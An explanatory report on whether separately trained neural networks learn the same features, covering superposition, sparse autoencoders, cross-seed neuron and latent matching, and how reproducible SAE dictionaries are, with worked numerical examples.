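# Feature universality across neural networks, and what it means for interpreting models that exceed human understanding

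## What a feature is and what universality claims

Feature universality is the hypothesis that separately trained neural networks learn to represent the same properties of their input. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure changes the weights until the outputs suit some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Engineers write the training procedure but not the weights, and nobody can tell what a network has learned by reading a list of a billion weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by breaking the network's internal computations into parts.

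Universality matters in practice because researchers have done much of their closest work on toy models or small ones. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that the lessons could carry over to large models if features recur, and that otherwise every new network will need a great deal of work of its own. A larger hope is that universality will help people interpret a network that outperforms them at some task, even though it may rely on patterns no person has ever noticed. Whether it can help depends on what "the same features" means, and researchers have meant several things by it.

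### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the network computes a list of numbers for the token, called the activation. In many layers, the network operates on each entry in the list separately, for instance by setting negative entries to zero. An entry treated this way is called a neuron.

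A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a network's activations represent. For example, a language model processing the word "dog" may represent "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" (Rai et al.). Some neurons in image models come close to representing a single feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

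The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular mix of many neurons. A space with n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to each other, but it holds exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. These directions overlap slightly, so an active feature makes its neighbours look a little active too. This interference does little harm if most features are absent most of the time.

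Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the trade-off in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They called the implications for real networks "very unclear".

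Superposition guarantees that some neurons will be polysemantic, because the network represents more features than it has neurons. But neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four kinds of input. Only one kind occurs at a time, and each is followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. This was one reason they stopped trying to build networks with monosemantic neurons and instead extracted features from ordinary networks after training.

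### Competing definitions of "feature"

The word "feature" has no settled definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things it can refer to, including directions in activation space, the nodes of a circuit and the units of an extraction tool, and identifies the last as the dominant current usage. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and committed firmly to none. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad, since it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, "a property that humans understand", would exclude an important chemical structure that AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might discover before anybody understands it. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular.

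Rai and colleagues define a feature as human-interpretable. That works for a survey of published findings, but it makes universal features interpretable by definition, even in very capable networks, where this should be tested by experiment. This report therefore defines a feature more broadly, as a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space, whether or not anyone can name it. A feature is interpretable if a person can state and test what activates it and what it does.

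*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong claim, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak claim, that they represent some features this way. The strong claim has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and one type of recurrent network encodes a token's position by concentric layers. Many cases support the weak claim, but it is hard to refute, and evidence that one model represents one feature as a direction does not establish the same for other features or other models.

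### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions rather than individual neurons, the usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. It encodes an activation x using a few active units out of many, then reconstructs x from that encoding. The units are called latents, though many papers also call them features.

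The first step is the encoder, which computes how active each latent is:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

It subtracts a baseline b_d from the activation, multiplies by a matrix of learned weights W_e, and adds an offset b_e for each latent. ReLU then sets every negative result to zero, so that most latents can stay off. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

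Each latent i has a direction d_i of length one, and the SAE adds these directions together in proportion to how active their latents are, starting from the baseline b (the same vector as b_d). The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over the data:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

Here x̂ is the reconstructed activation. The squared error term favors accurate reconstructions, while the second term penalizes total latent activity in proportion to λ, which pushes the SAE towards short descriptions. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could halve every f_i and double every d_i, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

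An invented layer has two neurons, and its SAE has three latents, for recipes, questions and French text. The baseline is (4, 5), the offsets are zero, and the latents' directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). For simplicity, the encoder and decoder use the same directions. An English recipe produces the activation (7, 5), and subtracting the baseline leaves (3, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of this with each direction, which gives 3, 0 and −1.8, and ReLU changes the −1.8 to 0. Only the recipe latent is on, so the decoder returns (4, 5) + 3 × (1, 0) = (7, 5), which matches the original activation. With λ at 0.1, the loss is therefore just the penalty, 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

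| Text | Activation | Latents: recipe, question, French | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English recipe | (7, 5) | 3, 0, 0 | (7, 5) | 0 |
| English question | (4, 7) | 0, 2, 0 | (4, 7) | 0 |
| French text | (1, 1) | 0, 0, 5 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| English recipe with a question | (7, 7) | 3, 2, 0 | (7, 7) | 0 |
| French recipe | (4, 1) | 0, 0, 3.2 | (2.08, 2.44) | 5.76 |

Both neurons are polysemantic. Both fall for French, but one rises for recipes and the other for questions, so neither isolates French. The latents separate all three properties except when the text is a French recipe. In that case, the recipe and French directions partly cancel, the recipe latent stays off, and the loss rises to 6.08. An exact solution exists (recipe 3, French 5), but this encoder doesn't produce it. If French recipes are rare, training will leave this error uncorrected.

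Real SAEs are much larger. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from a language model with one layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on them. They avoided stronger methods they knew of for finding sparse descriptions, partly because a strong enough method might recover features that the model itself could not use.

### Why a latent is only a candidate

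In the invented example the labels came first, but with a real network there are only the latents, and a person has to work out what each one tracks and whether the network uses it. An SAE is trained only on activations, so a latent might capture a pattern in the training text that doesn't affect the network's output.

Bricken and colleagues tested for this directly. One of their latents seemed to track Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When they subtracted the latent's contribution from the activation, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held the latent at its highest value, the effect was visible in the text the model produced. This is about the strongest evidence available for a single latent, but they acknowledge that they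 picked this latent and a few others because they were easy to check.

In the same study, a cluster of latents was active on roughly one token in ten million, and almost none of them made sense. Bricken and colleagues suspected an artefact of SAE training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list other failure modes of SAEs, including dead latents that never become active and duplicate latents. Some latents are instead active on a large share of all tokens, which looks wrong for a method meant to find sparse features. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the part of the activation space that these latents occupy and trained new SAEs on what was left. Few new latents of this kind appeared, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the model.

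A deeper difficulty is that the latents an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. In a larger dictionary, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent, an effect called feature splitting. For example, a single latent for Base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits) becomes three, and then many. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) argues that no size is the right one, because small dictionaries miss information and the latents of large ones often break down into combinations of simpler latents. At any size, an SAE can only cover a circle of weekdays with separate directions, and the number it uses will depend on its dictionary size.

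### Where the universality claim came from

The universality claim in its present form goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about image models. *Zoom In* makes three claims that it calls deliberately speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect them into understandable circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Others had already suggested the third idea under the name convergent learning.

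Their main example was the curve detector, a neuron in an early layer of InceptionV1 that responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Curve detectors come in families, with each member tuned to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. For example, they rotated images and found that as one detector's response weakened, the next one's strengthened. They also set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand and got much the same behaviour. A second family, the high-low frequency detectors, responds to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other, and seems to help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background.

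Olah and colleagues found both families in four image models of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). They also saw a couple of such low-level features form in models trained on photographs of places instead of the usual object dataset. They called this evidence anecdotal. It covered simple visual features, and they did not know whether those were typical. They also noted that comparing networks by correlation alone can mislead, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies are different features but will be active on many of the same pictures.

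### Three claims under one name

Discussions of universality often conflate three claims that can be true or false independently. The first is that different networks share features. The second is that the method used to extract features finds the same ones each time someone runs it. The third is that networks share features with people.

The claim about the tool is hard to separate from the claim about networks because researchers see most features only through a tool. Suppose someone trains an SAE on each of two networks and the latents do not match. The networks may differ, or the mismatch may come from SAE training, which might give different latents on two runs even with a single network. A good match is ambiguous too. Bricken and colleagues found many matches between two networks that differed only in their random starting point, but they concede that the latents could still come from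 the extraction method if it errs consistently.

Only the claim about people bears directly on readability. Two protein models could learn the same chemical regularity, and an SAE could extract it on every run, without any chemist being able to say what it was. Something similar has happened on a small scale. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, found a large cluster of rarely active latents whose encoder weights nearly all shared one direction. The same direction formed across random seeds, which suggested to him that it belonged to the model and was not an artefact, but he could not interpret it.

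Conversely, each network might have its own features, all of them readable. Interpretation would then be slow, because researchers would have to start again with each model, but nothing would prevent it. Shared features therefore save labour, but whether they also make a network more readable depends on a further argument about why features recur.

A network can also share a feature with people who didn't have the concept beforehand. Biologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) notes, so nobody was surprised to find them in an image model. High-low frequency detectors, which respond to a contrast between sharp and blurred texture, confused Olah and colleagues at first, but seemed simple and elegant once they had worked them out. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn new concepts from a network, although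 this contrast is easy to show in a picture, and a regularity in protein chemistry may not be.

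## Do retrained models learn the same features?

The most direct test is to train the same network design twice on the same data and change only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and sometimes the order of the training data. If the two networks learn different features, then features depend partly on chance, and nobody should expect them to recur in networks that differ more. If they learn the same features, the seed did not determine them, but the test can't show whether the data or the design did, because both were the same in each run.

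There is no reason to expect neuron 12 in one network to correspond to neuron 12 in another, because shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Researchers therefore run both networks on the same inputs and look for neurons whose activations rise and fall together. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two activations always change in the same direction and in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one always falls in exact proportion as the other rises.

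### Matching neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) ran an early version of this test in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers based on AlexNet, each from a different random starting point. The four were almost equally accurate, classifying 58.7% to 58.8% of validation images correctly. Li and colleagues then paired up the neurons of two networks, layer by layer, in two ways. The first matched each neuron with its most correlated partner in the other network, even if another neuron already had that partner. The second allowed each partner to be used only once.

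The best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, so some features recurred almost exactly while others seemed to appear in only one network. Of the five convolutional layers, the first had the closest matches and the fourth had the weakest. The second method often gave neurons much worse partners than the first. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six neurons to cover human faces and the other only five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. They also found that groups of neurons in the two networks covered much the same low-dimensional spaces even where the individual neurons differed.

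Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked the same question about language models. By then, toy models, including small networks trained on group arithmetic, had given mixed evidence. They used five seeds each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, with supporting experiments on Pythia-160M, and measured correlations over 100 million tokens. The best of thousands of candidates will correlate with almost anything to some degree, so they subtracted a baseline:

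excess correlation of a neuron = best correlation with any neuron in the other model − best correlation with any random mix of neurons in the other model

They averaged this over the other four models. The random mixes come from the same activations, so a neuron scores highly only if the other model has a single neuron that is active on the same inputs.

In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal at a threshold of 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) and higher in GPT2-small (4.16%). Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. They included neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, neurons that tracked position in the text, and neurons for places in Canada or Japan. Universal neurons were also rarely active, as one would expect of neurons that respond to a single feature.

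The higher share in GPT2-small led Gurnee and colleagues to wonder whether larger models share fewer neurons. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) raises another possibility, that the subtracted baseline varies with model size. It suggests using a fixed baseline to separate the two effects. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has a lower share than GPT2-small (124 million parameters) but is not much larger.

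The figure of 1–5% also depends heavily on the threshold. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the test on five GPT2-small models at several points in training. Late in training, 5.71% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.5, 11.33% at 0.4 and 2.41% at 0.6. More than 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than setting all the others to zero. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model barely uses about 94% of its neurons, which is surprising enough to need independent replication.

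### Matching latents

Two networks may share many features even if few of their neurons match. If they store features in superposition, each could represent the same feature with a different mix of neurons, and a search for matching neurons would miss it. Bricken and colleagues therefore compared SAE latents rather than neurons.

They trained two one-layer transformers (the standard design for language models), A and B, on the same data with the same settings but different seeds. They then trained an SAE on each, using the same settings but activations from different tokens. For each of the 4,096 latents in A's SAE, they found the latent in B's SAE whose activations correlated most with it over 40,960,000 tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the networks' neurons in the same way.

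The gap between these medians is the main evidence that networks share features which their neurons obscure. The gap may be a little inflated, since each latent had thousands of candidate partners and each neuron only 512. A correlation of 0.72 is also far from a perfect match, since it means one latent accounts for about half of the variance in the other (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

Bricken and colleagues examined four latents in detail. For each, they wrote a rule that scores how typical a piece of text is of the latent's category. The DNA rule, for example, looks for strings of the letters A, T, C and G.

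| Latent in A | Correlation with best match in B | Correlation with the handwritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| DNA sequences | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Hebrew script | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Base64 text | 0.85 | 0.38 |

In every case, the latent in A follows its counterpart in B more closely than it follows the rule. Errors in the rules partly explain this. The DNA rule misses sequences that contain spaces, and the Base64 rule also accepts other kinds of code. But the pattern suggests that the two networks have also learned some of the same details that a label such as "Hebrew script" leaves out.

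These four are among the hand-picked latents, and all four correlations are well above the median. A latent may match poorly because the networks differ, or only because the two SAEs do. The SAEs probably account for some of the mismatch, since Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two large SAEs trained on the same model shared only 30% of their latents.

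### Whether matched latents do the same thing

Activation correlation measures whether two latents are active on the same tokens, but not how they affect the output. For instance, two latents could both be active at the ends of sentences, while one makes a full stop more likely and the other a question mark. Their activations would be highly correlated, but it would be wrong to call them the same feature.

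This is easy to check in a one-layer model, because each latent's effect on the prediction is roughly a fixed list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. A positive number means the latent makes that token more likely to come next. These numbers are the latent's logit weights, and the correlation between two latents' logit weights is their logit-weight similarity.

The two measures often differed. The Arabic latents had an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation of only 0.23. The most extreme pair had an activation correlation of 0.98 and a negative logit-weight correlation. Both latents in that pair activate on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE that appears in citations such as "@pone.0082392".

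The two latents have the same function, predicting the full stop after "pone". The full stop is the only token with a high weight in both lists. Bricken and colleagues think the other weights are interference from superposition and may not matter, because other parts of the network already make those tokens implausible there. But a plain correlation counts every token in the vocabulary equally, so the many irrelevant weights can obscure the agreement on the full stop.

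They therefore built a third measure that uses only the weight of the token that actually comes next. At each position j in the text, a latent i gets an attribution score:

attribution score = f_i(t_j) × v_i(t_{j+1})

A latent's score is f_i(t_j) · v_i(t_{j+1}), its activity on the current token times its logit weight for the next one. If a latent's activity on "pone" is 4 and its weight for the full stop is 5, the score is 20 when a full stop follows. Its weight for "banana" counts only when "banana" comes next, and the score is 0 wherever the latent is off. The attribution similarity of two latents is the correlation between their scores over a random sample of text.

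Across the dictionary, attribution similarity followed activation similarity quite closely, so latents that were active together generally helped predict the same tokens. Bricken and colleagues concluded that activation correlation measured both kinds of similarity well enough for their one-layer models.

That conclusion seems reasonable, but the check is not fully independent. Activity is one of the two factors in the attribution score, so latents that are active on the same tokens are more likely to have similar scores. Their scores could still differ, and would have opposite signs if one latent made the next token more likely and the other made it less likely. A more direct test would switch off each latent in turn and record which predictions got worse, but Bricken and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation to do for every latent. The shortcut also doesn't work in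 deeper networks, where a latent in an early layer affects the output partly through later layers. Those layers respond differently to different inputs, so no fixed list of weights describes the latent's effect.

The PLOS ONE latents also illustrate how much the data matter. Bricken and colleagues estimate from them that at least one in 10,000 tokens in the training text is an abbreviation for a PLOS journal. We would not expect a network trained on novels to learn such a feature, whatever its seed. The match between A and B rules out the starting weights as the cause of the feature, but a network with different training data or a different design might not have it. Bricken and colleagues call the comparison between A and B "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for".

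Training adds structure that the text alone does not supply. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each of A's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the resulting network. Many of the SAE's latents responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. A sharper control would match the latents of two shuffled networks against each other. This would show how much of the 0.72 remains when the networks share only the text they process, not the effects of training.

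### Larger models and more seeds

One-layer transformers are very different from the models people use, and newer experiments study models that are somewhat closer. Many use the Pythia family of language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) released Pythia models trained from nine additional seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In these runs, the seed also changes the order of the training data. The researchers found that training mostly followed the same course across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs.

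*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint on nine seeds of Pythia-70M, is the closest successor to the A/B comparison. McCann trained an SAE on one network and applied it, unchanged, to the others. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than returning the average activation every time. McCann then looked for the single rotation that best aligned one network's activations with the other's. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance.

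The need for rotation is unsurprising because these activations come from the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Unlike a neuron, an entry in that total has no special role, so each network can store the same feature in a different direction. Researchers can therefore compare the activity of two latents across networks even when they can't compare the latents' raw directions.

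The recovery in reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when no features are shared. In a much smaller model that McCann also studied, the SAE did nearly as well on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The activity of individual latents is better evidence. Before the rotation, a latent's activity on one network had almost no correlation with its activity on another. Afterwards, the average correlation was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, and 15–51% of latents exceeded 0.5. These figures are not comparable with Bricken and colleagues' 0.72, because McCann compared each latent with itself on the other network and did not search for the best match. McCann's results suggest that much of the dictionary carries over, but far from all of it.

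Other researchers have compared attention heads, the transformer components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) finds that one type, the "1-back" head, develops at highly consistent times during training across Pythia models with different random seeds.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) looked at all types of head. They trained 50 copies each of models with two, four and eight layers, and five copies of GPT2-small. For each head, they found the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention pattern. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The 0.70 is hard to interpret because attention scores are never negative and many heads put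 most of their attention on the first token, so two heads with different functions can still look fairly similar.

The dip in the middle layers is more informative than the number itself, because Li and colleagues found something similar in image models a decade earlier. Early layers stay close to the input and late layers stay close to the output. Every copy has the same input and output, so networks may have the most freedom in the middle. Whatever the reason, mechanisms found in the middle of one network most need to be checked in another.

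The parts of a network that differ after retraining can still be important. Bali and colleagues found that, in deeper layers, unstable heads mattered more to the model's output than their stable neighbours. Nandan and colleagues reported the opposite for neurons. Bali and colleagues also found that heads became considerably more stable when training included weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights. Universality therefore depends partly on the training procedure, even when the data and the design are fixed.

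None of the retrained networks in these experiments has more than 410 million parameters. McCann names replication above 10 billion parameters as the main test still to be done. This would be expensive because it requires training a large model several times just to compare the copies.

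## Does the extraction method find the same features twice?

Researchers can find out how much of a mismatch between two networks comes from the SAEs by training two SAEs on the same activations from one network, changing only the random starting weights. Any disagreement between the two dictionaries then comes from the extraction method.

### Matching two dictionaries

This comparison is easier than one between networks. Both dictionaries are sets of directions in the same activation space, so researchers can compare them without rotating either set or running text through the network. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For close pairs, it largely matches activation correlation. Leask compared two SAEs trained on GPT-2 and found that for pairs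 of features with a cosine above 0.5, either measure accounted for 87% of the variance in the other.

As with neurons, researchers can match each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary or require one-to-one pairs. For one-to-one matching they use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity without trying every possible pairing. A pair counts as the same latent if its similarity reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. That allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is much smaller than chance would produce, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles.

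Suppose two invented SAEs have three latents each, with all six directions in a plane. The first SAE has P at 0°, Q at 40° and R at 150°. The second has X at 15°, Y at 90° and Z at 220°. The cosine similarities are:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.97 | 0.00 | −0.77 |
| Q | 0.91 | 0.64 | −1.00 |
| R | −0.71 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

P and Q both have X as their nearest neighbour, with similarities above 0.7, so two of the three latents count as shared under the nearest-neighbour rule. In one-to-one matching, X can be paired only once. Pairing P with X, Q with Y and R with Z gives the highest total similarity, 0.97 + 0.64 + 0.34 = 1.95. Only P and X reach 0.7, so one latent in three counts as shared.

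Paulo and Belrose tried both rules on real SAEs and got almost the same answer. For their own, stricter criterion, they matched the SAEs' latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

### How many latents come back

The main test used two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. The 30% figure comes from SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model.

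The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were added. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unique however many SAEs one trained. Overlap between SAEs decreased with dictionary size and increased with training time.

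Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict which passages activate the latent. Yet the latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses latents that a person could have understood.

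Earlier results had shown much more overlap. When Leask compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a neighbour above 0.7. Those were ReLU SAEs, trained with the usual penalty on total activity. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which instead keep the k most active latents for each token and set the rest to zero. When they compared SAE types on GPT-2, the ones trained with a penalty had more latents in common.

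In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Most latents were near one extreme or the other, and the average reappearance rate was about 75%.

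They then repeated the measurement with other types of SAE, including JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold for becoming active. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
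| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable, but it also reconstructs the activations least well. It may be stable partly because it leaves out the detail on which the other types differ. The trade-off between stability and accuracy varies by SAE type, though. JumpReLU comes close to the middle TopK SAE in accuracy with about a third as many unstable latents.

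More training doesn't remove the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. The share also varies widely between models. It stayed below 5% in every setting they tried on Gemma-2 2B, but reached 47% for an SAE with 65,536 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M.

No single number describes how reproducible SAEs are. The 75% average on GPT-2 and the 42% on Pythia-160M are compatible because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to agree, used twice as many latents, and studied the output of a feed-forward layer, while Gerasimov and colleagues studied the residual stream.

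Small changes to training can matter as much as the type of SAE. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among live latents, the share that met the strict encoder-and-decoder criterion rose from under 2% to about 35% across three seeds. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one SAE. Jedryszek and Crook suspect most of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary, but did not train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

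### What the unstable latents contain

An unstable latent could be noise from training, or it could reflect something in the network that each SAE describes differently. Gerasimov and colleagues first tested how much these latents matter by switching off a random set of stable latents and, separately, a random set of unstable ones. They made the unstable set four times as large because unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Removing the unstable latents still barely affected the reconstruction, while removing the stable ones damaged it substantially. The same was true of GPT-2's next-token predictions when the researchers put the altered reconstruction back into the model.

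The two groups also differ in content. A typical description of an unstable latent is "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while a typical description of a stable one is the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. So the latents that depend on the seed largely represent word fragments, at least in GPT-2.

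Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable latents of different SAEs at least occupy the same part of the activation space. This can happen even when no individual latents match, as two invented dictionaries for a three-dimensional region show. The first uses the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The second uses (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also at right angles to each other. The highest cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is 2/3, so no latents match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both dictionaries describe the activation (4, 1, 1) exactly. The first needs all three latents, at 4, 1 and 1, while the second needs only two, at 3 and 3. For other activations the first needs fewer latents, and for some the second would need a negative amount of a latent, which isn't possible in an SAE. Which dictionary training produces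 depends on the data and, if the two are about equally good, on the starting weights.

Real unstable latents show signs of this. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, their directions effectively spread over about 450 to 500 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. The main dimensions of one SAE's unstable latents also captured another SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as they captured the first's. This overlap is only modest evidence, because a subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures about 60% of a random direction's squared length by chance. The researchers found stronger evidence when they trained a simple classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable latents from their directions, and it worked about as well on the other SAEs.

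Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs agreed on the plane far better than chance. This shows that crowding features into a few dimensions is enough to make latents unstable, but they note that it doesn't prove every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

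Combining latents from many separately trained SAEs is a practical remedy for some of the instability. The researchers pooled the latents of their SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief tuning, it reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE. Some of its latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during tuning, so those directions seem to help with reconstruction.

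### Whether there is a right dictionary to find

This evidence doesn't show whether the network has one true list of features that SAEs recover imperfectly, or no such list. Leask called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones), and tested SAEs of different sizes for completeness and atomicity.

SAE stitching tests whether an SAE is complete by adding latents from a larger SAE to it. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added latent duplicates it. Leask compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found 657 latents in the larger one with no close neighbour in the smaller one, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding these latents to the smaller SAE reduced its squared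 error by almost 10%.

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that many were sparse mixtures of other directions. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including scientists, famous people, German, and words beginning with E. These mixtures arise because SAE training favours using few latents at once. With three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every coloured shape, but each coloured shape needs two active latents. Nine combined latents, such as "blue square", can describe the same shapes with one active latent each, so an SAE with room for nine will tend to learn those instead. The decomposition is incomplete, since the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, but it counts against the idea that larger dictionaries come closer to basic units.

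Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view. They start from a postulate, a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. A model has M fixed directions a_1 to a_M, which they call atoms, and its activation for any text x is

f(x) = z_1(x)a_1 + z_2(x)a_2 + … + z_M(x)a_M

The amounts z_i(x) are never negative, and at most K of them are positive for any one text. M can be far larger than the number of dimensions. The atoms are the columns of a matrix A, and there must be a fixed γ > 0 such that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every vector v with at most 2K non-zero entries. This condition prevents an activation from having two different sparse descriptions. If u and u′ each had at most K non-zero entries and Au = Au′, then u − u′ would have at most 2K non-zero entries and A(u − u′) would be zero, so u and u′ would have to be equal.

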